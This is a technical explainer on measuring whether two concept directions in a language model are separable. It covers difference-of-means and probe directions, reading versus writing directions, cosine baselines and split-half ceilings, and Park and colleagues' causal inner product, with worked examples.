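# Measuring whether two concept directions in a neural network are separable

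## What a concept direction is, and what "separable" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. At each layer, the network computes thousands of numbers for each word in the text, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A popular idea in the field, the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. For example, true statements would differ from false ones along one direction, positive sentiment from negative along another, and perhaps right from wrong along a third. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

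If truth and moral value each have a direction, someone could change what a model represents as true without changing what it represents as good, but only if the two directions are separable. "Separable" has at least four meanings in this literature, and the same pair of concepts can be separable in one sense but not in another.

### Activations, layers and the step to words

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 48 in Gemma-3-12B, for example). Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*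 (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines this running total, the *residual stream*, as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks so far.

An *activation*, usually written h, is the vector that the network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes a text. In Llama-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model that many researchers in this area have used, h has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. *Gears Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares the residual stream to a communication channel between the network's components, an idea it credits to Anthropic's first paper. If researchers add a vector to the stream at layer 14, every later layer computes with the altered total.

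To get from activations to words, the model takes the last token's activation at the last layer and compares it with a fixed vector for each word in its vocabulary, the word's *unembedding vector*. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. With u(y) for the unembedding vector of the word y, the rule is

P(y) ∝ exp(h · u(y))

A rescaling step comes just before this. Teaching material from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, folds most of it into the neighbouring weights and leaves out the rest to keep the explanation intuitive. Under the rule, everything except the two words being compared cancels out of the odds between them.

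log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h · (u("queen") − u("king"))

So at the last layer, the difference between two word vectors is a direction for something like gender, and the activation affects the choice between those two words only through its component along that direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) built their theory on this formula in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the middle layers, researchers have to estimate directions from examples, because a lot of computation still lies between those layers and the words. Lee and colleagues point out that experimenters usually find the clearest directions in these layers.

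### Three ways of finding a direction

To study the concept of truth, for example, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote thousands of simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models, and recorded the activation at each statement's final punctuation mark. These activations form two clouds of points, one for true statements and one for false ones.

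The simplest way to get a direction out of this is the *difference of means*. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Computing v requires no training or tuning, but v contains everything that differs on average between the two clouds, and truth may be only part of that. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. A direction built from those statements alone could easily be partly a direction for likely wording. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Pooling the plain and negated statements cancels much of the likelihood component and keeps the truth component, and probes from the pooled set generalised better to other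 kinds of statement.

The same problem occurs in image models. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated directions for 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, so their directions came out similar, and pushing a picture towards "necktie" can also add a mustache. This result doesn't show whether the network itself fails to distinguish neckties from facial hair, because the photographs alone could have produced it.

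*Logistic regression* is the usual way to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from an activation vector h. It fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that 1/(1 + exp(−(w · h + b))) matches the true/false labels as closely as possible. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary that best divides the true examples from the false ones. Because training optimizes only how well the probe classifies examples, w picks up any feature that helps, including correlated concepts. Park and colleagues give the example that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness. Features unrelated to the concept can also affect w. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where truth lies along one direction and an irrelevant feature lies along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. Variation in the irrelevant feature then adds noise to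 the truth score, and logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to reduce that noise.

The remaining approach uses carefully matched examples. A researcher collects *pairs* that differ in one concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", or the words "king" and "queen", and averages the differences between their vectors. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is the difference of means computed on better examples. Park and colleagues applied this approach to the unembedding vectors of LLaMA-2 for 27 concepts, including gender, plural and several language pairs. For 26 of them, the differences within pairs aligned with a common direction much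 better than the differences within random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

Good pairs are hard to find, however. Park and colleagues say this about pairs of whole prompts even for grammatical concepts, and the problem looks much worse for moral value. Changing "She returned the wallet" into a wrong act also changes the events, the emotional tone and probably how common the sentence is. Averaging over many pairs removes incidental differences, such as which wallet or which city, but not differences that are the same in every pair.

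Sometimes the choice of method hardly matters. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) estimated a sentiment direction in the small model GPT-2 from adjectives in template film reviews. The difference of means and the logistic-regression weights had a cosine similarity of 0.991, where 1 means the same direction. However, the examples were very tidy, and the directions came from the model's first layer. "The truth direction" is always shorthand for the direction that one method extracted from one set of examples at one layer of one model, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about such a direction has no definite content unless those details are specified. Some concepts may have no single direction. Several language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

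### Reading a concept and writing it

Researchers do two quite different things with a direction. One is to score an activation:

score = w · h

Here w is a *reading direction*. A higher score means, as far as this probe can tell, more of the concept. The other is to alter the activation by adding some multiple of a *writing direction* v:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the concept. Researchers can also *ablate* a direction, which means removing the part of the activation that lies along it. With v scaled to length 1,

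h → h − (h · v)v

The dot product h · v measures how far the activation h extends along v. Subtracting (h · v)v from h removes the component along v and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of a glowing film review and added increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction. The model's continuations became steadily more hostile but stayed fairly coherent. When they ablated the direction on a standard set of film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at telling good reviews from bad.

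It's tempting to use one vector for both jobs, and people often do. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why this can go wrong, in a field where the recordings come from brains. Suppose there are two measurement channels. Channel 1 records the brain signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat:

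x₁ = s + d  
x₂ = d

The best way to read the signal is to subtract, x₁ − x₂, so the reading direction is (1, −1). It puts as much weight on channel 2 as on channel 1, although channel 2 contains no signal. The direction for writing the signal is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in channel 1. Adding (1, −1) instead would change the recordings as if the signal had gone up by two and the heartbeat had gone down by one. Haufe and colleagues call the reading direction an extraction filter and the writing direction an activation pattern. They warn that a surgeon who treated large classifier weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

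The general rule is short. If the two clouds have different centres but the same spread, which the covariance matrix Σ describes, then the best linear reader is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

while the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, is the pattern along which the classes actually differ. The two coincide when the clouds are round, with equal variance in every direction. When the clouds are stretched and tilted, the Σ⁻¹ rotates the reader away from directions with a lot of irrelevant variation. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples the class centres differ only in channel 1, and the optimal reader still gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

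None of this proves that the gap is large in real networks, so its size has to be measured experimentally. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers by inserting artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into medical images. Comparing activations with and without the concept gave them its true direction. The difference of means lay closer to that direction than the classifier weights did, even though the classifier weights separated the images better.

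Sadeghi and Becker made the most systematic comparison for language models. They built a range of directions, from a covariance-adjusted reader to the plain difference of means, and tested each as both a probe and a writing direction in three models. To keep the comparison fair, they made every push disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best direction for reading was not the best for writing. The best readers reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, meaning that a random positive example outscored a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89. Directions nearer the difference of means were better for writing. On truthfulness, the best reader shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did, but on sentiment it did about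 as well.

Marks and Tegmark had found something similar for truth. They measured how far a push along a direction made the model treat false statements as true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full success. With directions from the city statements, LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the difference of means, even though the two probes classified about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

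Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) give an extreme case in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. With an ordinary least-squares probe, which decoded birth years very well, the error was 13.7, the same as with no swap. With a probe trained with a penalty on large weights, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained directly on the outcome of such swaps.

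The reason is that least squares sets the weight along each principal axis of the data to the covariance with the target divided by the variance of the activations. Many axes have almost no variance, so dividing by it can turn a chance correlation into an enormous weight. The penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor. Part of the distance between reader and writer therefore comes from careless fitting, and a researcher can reduce it, but in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments some distance remained even with well-chosen penalties.

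Lee and colleagues draw the matching distinction between forming a representation and using it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that later layers rely on it requires an intervention.

### Four meanings of "separable"

Suppose concepts A and B each have a reading direction and a writing direction. When researchers call A and B separable, they may mean any of the following.

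- The directions for A and B stand at a wide angle, at or near 90 degrees.
- The model's output can combine any value of A with any value of B.
- A probe for A does no better than guessing when it has to sort examples by B.
- Moving an activation along A's writing direction leaves the score on B's reading direction unchanged.

You can compute the angle between two concept directions from their vectors alone, without running the model again. But the angle between two concepts' reading directions can differ from the angle between their writing directions.

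Two concepts are *causally separable*, in Park and colleagues' term, if their values can be combined freely. Their example is language and gender, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not causally separable, because no word can make both switches. Truth and moral value seem to meet the definition easily, since reports of kind acts and of cruel acts can each be true or false. But causal separability is a property of the concepts, and we can't infer much from it alone about how a particular network stores them.

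Probe results depend heavily on the examples. If every true sentence in a collection describes a kindness and every false one describes a cruelty, a probe that perfectly separates true sentences from false ones will also perfectly separate kindness from cruelty, regardless of how the network represents truth and kindness.

The intervention test is the only one of the four that mixes the two sorts of direction. At the layer where the push happens, its outcome is plain algebra:

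w_B · (h + αv_A) = w_B · h + α(w_B · v_A)

Adding α times A's *writer* to an activation changes B's score by α times the dot product of B's *reader* with A's writer. That product can be large when the two readers are perpendicular and zero when they aren't, so the angle between the readers and the effect of the intervention can lead to opposite conclusions about separability. At later layers this formula is not enough, because the network has done further computation on the altered activation, so the experimenter has to run the model and measure the change in B's score.

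An example shows why it matters which meaning of "separable" is used. Suppose a model has learned from years of text that a certain painkiller is safe, and new trials then show that the drug damages the liver. The developers want to update the model to reflect the new finding without changing its assessment that patients should not be harmed. But in ordinary text, "safe" often appears with "good" and "harmful" with "bad", so a direction estimated from such text may mix safety with goodness. Moving the model's activations along that direction far enough to change its assessment of the drug might also change how bad it rates harm.

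Some moral judgements should change when the facts do. "Doctors should prescribe this painkiller" was reasonable advice before the trials and is bad advice after them, even though no values have changed. So the developers can't require every moral judgement to stay the same. They need to know which of the four kinds of separability, if any, would let them correct the belief about the drug without changing the concern for patients.

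## Raw cosine similarity: what the angle between two directions shows

The developers in the painkiller example could start with the cheapest of the four checks, the angle between their truth direction and their moral-value direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Dividing by the lengths means that only the directions count. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees and a cosine of 0.1 to 84 degrees.

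Suppose the developers measure a cosine similarity of 0.1. To interpret it, they need to compare it with the cosine between unrelated directions and the cosine between two estimates of the same direction.

### The chance level

Two random vectors often point in similar directions in three dimensions, but almost never in thousands of dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation of how large their cosine typically is. If both vectors have length 1 and we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and all axes are equivalent, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

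For d = 4,096 that is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. But the derivation assumes that directions point every way equally often. Activations vary a lot along some axes and hardly at all along others, and directions estimated from them lean towards the same few axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts the axes in effective use with the *participation ratio*. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis of the activations,

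PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The participation ratio (PR) equals the number of dimensions, d, when the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 when all of it lies along a single line. Random vectors drawn from a distribution with a given PR have cosines of typical size 1/√PR. If the developers' activations vary along only 100 effective dimensions, the typical cosine between random vectors is about 0.1, so their result is unremarkable. With fewer effective dimensions, this cosine is larger.

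*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the effect in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. The vectors that a layer added to the residual stream clustered in roughly 500 to 800 of them. Cosines between the vectors that neighbouring layers added at unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice what the simple formula gives. That is milder than the 100-dimension case, but the texts were ordinary Wikipedia articles, and a few hundred short statements with similar wording could easily vary along fewer dimensions. It's therefore safer to measure how large cosines get by chance than to rely on the formula, for example by shuffling the true/false labels many times and recomputing the direction and its cosines each time.

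A shared background can also inflate cosines. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that activations clustered by prompt type, and that these clusters dominated the angles between individual activations until each cluster's average was subtracted. When a direction is computed as the difference between two groups' mean activations, the subtraction already cancels any background the groups share.

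### The split-half ceiling

Estimation noise pulls cosines towards zero. Each estimated direction is the true one plus some error, and errors from separate samples point in unrelated directions. Let r_A be the cosine between two estimates of concept A from separate halves of the data, and r_B the same for B. Then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A r_B)

so even two identical concepts would reach only √(r_A r_B), not 1.

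This ceiling can be surprisingly low. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write about two million short stories in matched pairs for 1,036 contrasts, such as an agent that really pursues a goal versus one that only games the reward. They computed the difference of means for each contrast in several models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. With 8 stories on each side, two separate estimates of the same direction had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, as expected if the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of stories. Estimates from two halves of the full set had a cosine of at least 0.994.

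With 8 stories a side, a researcher could compare a concept with itself under another name, get a cosine similarity of about 0.43, and conclude that the two were 65 degrees apart. Good classification doesn't rule out this error. The eight-story directions already sorted new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93.

Comparing a concept's directions from two random halves of the data measures only sampling noise. If both halves contain the same speakers or sentence template, the directions will agree partly for that reason, and directions for different concepts will also look more alike. The halves need to differ in any feature, other than the concept itself, that might affect the directions.

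### Four emotions in a speech model

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, split the data this way for Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. For each of four emotions, Kuli subtracted the average activation for neutral speech from the average for that emotion, then compared directions from five of the ten speakers with directions from the other five.

At layer 24, the angry directions from two groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65, and the angry and surprise directions had a cosine of 0.60. For happy, the corresponding values were 0.60 and 0.59. Anger therefore differed from surprise hardly more than it differed between two groups of speakers, although 0.60 would look like a moderate overlap if the ceiling were 1 rather than 0.65. Sadness was distinct, since its cosine between speaker groups was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other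 emotion. When Kuli used all ten speakers for every direction, different emotions looked more alike, and about a third of that apparent similarity came from the shared voices.

The neutral baseline can raise the cosines too. If the averages for angry, surprised and neutral speech formed an equilateral triangle, the angry and surprise directions would be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, just because both start from the neutral average. But the sad direction also starts there and is less similar to the other two, so the baseline alone doesn't explain the overlap between angry and surprise.

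Moshi represents the difference between anger and surprise. A probe at the same layer distinguished angry recordings from surprised ones with 88% accuracy on speakers left out of training, compared with 50% for guessing. So a high cosine between two difference-of-means directions does not show that the network has merged the two concepts.

It did matter for steering, though. When Kuli added the angry direction, an automatic classifier gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.18 for angry and 0.33 for happy. The surprise direction also produced speech that sounded more happy than surprised, while the sad direction produced sad speech. For anger, removing half of the component that the emotions shared raised the angry probability to 0.29 and cut happy to 0.16. Removing all of it left angry at 0.02, so much of what made the speech sound angry was in the shared component. These results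 come from one model and one classifier, with no human listeners.

### Concepts that fill several dimensions

A single angle makes sense only if each concept has a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks this with the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. When that average is low, one vector is a poor summary of the concept. Weekdays, for example, are arranged in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions to represent.

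Researchers compare such planes and larger subspaces with *principal angles*. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Two adjacent walls of a room meet in a vertical line, so their first principal angle is 0 degrees and their second is 90. The average of the two angles wouldn't show that the walls share a line.

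*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) explains how to compute the principal angles between two subspaces. The columns of the matrix Q_A are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the other. The singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the principal angles.

The angles expected by chance are also different for subspaces. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that random low-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions had a mean principal angle of 88.7 degrees. The first principal angle is smaller than the mean because it is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. For two random 10-dimensional subspaces of that stream, it is typically around 85 degrees.

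### One model, many possible angles

Chance levels and ceilings help only if the angle is a fact about the model in the first place. At the last layer there is a good argument that it isn't. After the final rescaling, an activation h affects the output only through its dot products with the unembedding vectors u(y). Pick any invertible matrix A, meaning any rotation, stretch or skew that can be undone, and make two changes at once:

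h → Ah  
u(y) → A⁻ᵀu(y)

Here A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The two changes cancel, because

(Ah) · (A⁻ᵀu(y)) = h · u(y)

Every word keeps exactly the same probability after every text, but the angles between word vectors change.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (0, 1), which are perpendicular. If we replace every activation (h₁, h₂) with (h₁, h₂ − h₁), we can keep both scores the same by leaving the gender direction at (1, 0) and changing the language direction to (1, 1), since (h₁, h₂ − h₁) · (1, 1) = h₂. The cosine between the two directions rises from 0 to 0.71.

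Both versions have the same prediction loss, so minimizing it doesn't favour either one. Penalties on large weights and the details of the optimizer may favour some versions, but for reasons unrelated to gender or language. Park and colleagues raised this problem and proposed the causal inner product as a better way to measure angles.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns the argument into a general test. If two sets of weights compute the same function but give different values for a quantity, that quantity describes the weights and not the function. Cosines and principal angles stay the same only when the change from one set to the other rotates the space or scales it evenly. Any invertible linear change preserves whether two subspaces share a line. It also preserves the dot product of a reading direction with a writing direction, because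 a matrix M that changes the writing directions changes the reading directions by M⁻ᵀ. The immediate effect on B's score of pushing along A, w_B · v_A, is therefore the same in every version.

In models such as Llama, angles in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for truth and moral value, are not arbitrary in the way that they are at the output. Suppose we apply a skew A to everything that the blocks write to the residual stream and undo it wherever a block reads. This would change what the model computes, because the model divides each activation by a measure of its length before a block reads it, and a skew changes some lengths more than others. Only rotations and uniform scaling leave the computation unchanged, and neither affects a cosine.

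Directions can again be rescaled inside the attention blocks, which match "query" vectors to "key" vectors by dot product. Stretching the queries along one axis and shrinking the keys along it by the same factor leaves these dot products unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarities between keys. Yao and colleagues point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. With this method, two equivalent versions of a model could discard different tokens.

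The angles measured in a model are facts about the particular set of weights that training produced. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that nobody should generalise from those angles until other training runs have produced the same ones. This limit matters little to developers who want to edit one model, but much more for a claim that language models in general represent truth and value separately.

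### Perpendicular readers can give related scores

Even when the angle is well defined, perpendicular reading directions may give scores that depend on each other. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove that in three or more dimensions neither orthogonality nor statistical independence implies the other.

Two scores can be statistically dependent even when their reading directions are perpendicular. For example, suppose activations are spread evenly over the surface of a unit sphere, and the two scores are the first two coordinates. The reading directions are perpendicular, but the squares of all the coordinates add up to 1, so when the first coordinate is close to 1, the second has to be close to 0.

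For the other half, they construct activations for which two non-perpendicular directions have independent scores. Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example is a simpler case, in which the direction (1, −1) recovers the brain signal and (0, 1) recovers the heartbeat. If the signal and the heartbeat are independent, so are the two scores, although the cosine between the directions is −0.71.

Whether two probes' scores correlate depends on how the activations are distributed as well as on the angle between the probes' directions. A truth probe and a value probe could have exactly perpendicular directions and still give correlated scores on ordinary text.

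### What cosine does predict

Cosine is still useful in practice. Several studies from 2026 computed cosines and then checked them against what the models did.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from antonyms such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For example, they pushed the activations at "piano" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated the word more with "soft" or "hard". The cosine between two directions strongly predicted how far, and which way, a push along one shifted the model's answers on the other. The cosines also matched the correlations between the same scales in a survey of 1,750 Americans, so the overlaps seem to reflect real associations between the concepts.

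Lu and colleagues used cosines to predict a model's mistakes on questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They measured the cosine between the activations for the two separate questions and compared it with accuracy on the combined one. When they grouped the questions for Llama-3.2-3B by the size of the cosine, its correlation with accuracy was −0.855, meaning the model tended to fail more often when the two activations were closer. Grouping averages away most of the noise, though, so the correlation for single questions is probably much weaker.

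A third study, *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026), used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of learned features, each with its own direction. It measured the smallest push along a feature that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need smaller pushes. The rank correlation between crowding and the size of the push was −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B, no stronger than −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B, and about zero in Qwen3-8B among the features that responded at all. The likely reason is that a push along one feature also moves its neighbours, many of which also promote refusal. If so, crowding makes it easier to increase refusals but harder to move one concept alone.

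*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) predicts spillover between values from the dot products of their directions, but recommends also measuring the effect on generated text.

Cosine similarity predicted side effects poorly in the broadest test. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steering direction and scored behaviour showed a side effect. On behaviours left out of the fit, cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%. A common safety check is whether a steering direction has a low cosine with the refusal direction, but that cosine did not correlate positively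 with the actual change in refusals.

The two spillover experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap between their results. Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a single word and measured a choice between two adjectives, while Ong and colleagues pushed every token and scored whole replies, which gave the network far more opportunity to transform the push.

No similarity measure can account for some of the side effects, because measures such as cosine give the same value for A with B as for B with A. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs like this. Reading and writing directions allow for such cases, because w_B · v_A and w_A · v_B can have different signs.

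## The causal inner product: choosing the angle so that independent concepts are orthogonal

At the output of a language model, the ordinary angle between two concept directions depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues therefore started with pairs of concepts that ought to be orthogonal, such as gender and language, and looked for a rule for measuring angles that makes them orthogonal. They called this rule the causal inner product. When two concepts are orthogonal under it, pushing the model's output towards one should not change the other.

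### Concepts that can vary alone

In this framework, a concept is a feature of the output that can change while everything else stays the same. The preceding text affects the concept, and the concept affects the next word. After "Long live the", for example, gender affects whether the next word is "king" or "queen". Park and colleagues consider only concepts with two values, and they assume that the value can be read from the word itself, as with "king" (male) and "queen" (female). This assumption is reasonable for gender but problematic for truth.

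Gender and language are causally separable because every combination of their values has a word:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king | queen |
| French | roi | reine |

The definition depends only on which combinations are possible, even if some are rare. If most French texts were about men, gender and language would be correlated in the training data but still causally separable.

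### Turning a reader into a writer

The reading direction comes from the unembedding vectors u(y). If the model represents gender linearly, then u("queen") − u("king") and u("reine") − u("roi") point the same way. Park and colleagues call this shared direction the unembedding representation of the concept. With w_A for the reading direction of concept A, and y₀ and y₁ for two words that differ only in A, the output formula gives

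log [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = k (w_A · h)

The positive number k can differ between pairs of words, but the direction w_A is the same for all of them.

The writing direction comes from activations. Take two prompts that differ in how likely they make a female word, but not in anything separable from gender. The difference between their activations is the writing direction v_A, or embedding representation. Moving h along v_A has to raise the log-odds for A and leave the log-odds for every separable concept B where they were. By the formula above, that means

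w_A · v_A > 0  
w_B · v_A = 0

By definition, a writing direction in this sense does not affect concepts that are separable from its target. The hard part is finding prompts that differ in exactly one concept.

The causal inner product avoids this problem. Any inner product can be written as ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. For the ordinary dot product, M is the identity matrix. An inner product is *causal* if ⟨w_A, w_B⟩ = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts A and B.

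Suppose that such an M exists, and consider the vector Mw_A. Its dot product with w_A is positive, because that is the squared length of w_A. Its dot product with w_B is zero, because M makes the two readers orthogonal. These are the two conditions for a writing direction. If there are enough separable concepts to rule out all but one line in the space, Mw_A has to lie on that line, and so, up to length,

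v_A = M w_A

A researcher who knows M can therefore collect pairs of words, which is easy, and convert the resulting reader into a writer.

### The practical formula

In principle, one could find M by measuring thousands of separable concepts and solving for the matrix that makes them all orthogonal. Park and colleagues considered this infeasible and used the vocabulary instead. If someone picks a token at random from the model's vocabulary and reveals that it is French, this says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They therefore assume that for separable concepts the scores v_A · u and v_B · u are independent when u is the vector of a random token, with every token equally likely. The proof needs only that the scores are uncorrelated:

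v_Aᵀ C v_B = 0

Here C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary.

Now take d concepts that are all separable from one another, where d is the dimension of the space. Scale their reading directions to length 1 under M and make them the columns of a matrix G. Because the readers are orthogonal under M,

GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

Substituting v = Mw into the assumption gives

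GᵀMCMG = D⁻¹, so C = GD⁻¹Gᵀ

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Nothing determines those entries. In 4,096 dimensions a symmetric matrix has 8,390,656 free numbers, and orthogonality fixes 8,386,560 of them, which leaves 4,096. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing D, so they set it to the identity. Then C = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b  
v_A = C⁻¹w_A

Making the entries of D equal is convenient because a researcher then needs only C, which comes directly from the model's weights. With unequal entries, the researcher would also need to know the concept directions. The d separable concepts are orthogonal for any D, but the angles between overlapping concepts, such as two verb endings, depend on D.

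An equivalent procedure is *whitening*: multiply every unembedding vector by C^(−1/2), so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions, and then measure ordinary angles. (A different measure, which weights by the covariance of the activations, belongs with probe transfer.)

The skewed two-dimensional example from the discussion of cosine shows the formula at work. There the gender direction was (1, 0) and the language direction was (1, 1), with an ordinary cosine of 0.71. Suppose that the vocabulary consists of four words:

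king (−2, −1), queen (0, −1), roi (0, 1), reine (2, 1)

The variances are 2 and 1 and the covariance is 1, so C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The writing direction for gender is C⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −1). Its dot product with the language direction is zero, so adding it changes gender without changing language. Adding gender's reading direction, (1, 0), would change both scores equally.

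But this result depends on the vocabulary being balanced. If we add two more masculine French words at the same point as "roi", French has three masculine words and one feminine. Gender and language are still causally separable, but they are correlated across the vocabulary, and the formula gives their directions a cosine of 0.25. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, many of them word fragments, and nobody has balanced it for every pair of concepts.

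### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the formula on the 27 concepts for which they had averaged word pairs in LLaMA-2-7B. The concepts included gender, plurals, language pairs, verb forms, capitalisation and word frequency, and each had between 4 and 63 word pairs. Every word had to be a single token, so words like "princess", which the model splits into "prin" and "cess", were excluded.

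The causal inner product was close to zero for most pairs of concepts. The larger values formed blocks, with the ten verb concepts overlapping with one another and the language pairs doing the same. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, probably because German capitalises all nouns and English capitalises some words that French and Spanish don't.

The ordinary dot product also roughly showed this pattern in LLaMA-2, but with some clear errors. Word frequency overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and English–French hardly overlapped with the other language pairs. The causal inner product reduced the frequency overlaps and increased those of English–French with French–German and French–Spanish. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product captured the relations between concepts, while the ordinary dot product did not capture them at all.

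The reading directions also worked on ordinary text. A direction built from French–Spanish word pairs separated the activations for French Wikipedia passages from those for Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not.

The intervention experiment used 15 prompts after which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". It added increasing multiples of C⁻¹w for gender to the last activation. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose steadily, while the log-odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. Adding the capitalisation direction instead raised the log-odds of "King" and hardly changed those of "queen", and adding the French–Spanish direction changed neither. When the multiple of the gender vector was large enough, the five most likely words after "Long live the" were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

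The push sometimes changed more than gender. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", it made "woman" the most likely next word, ahead of "queen", so the top word no longer indicated royalty.

### The objection that whitening makes everything orthogonal

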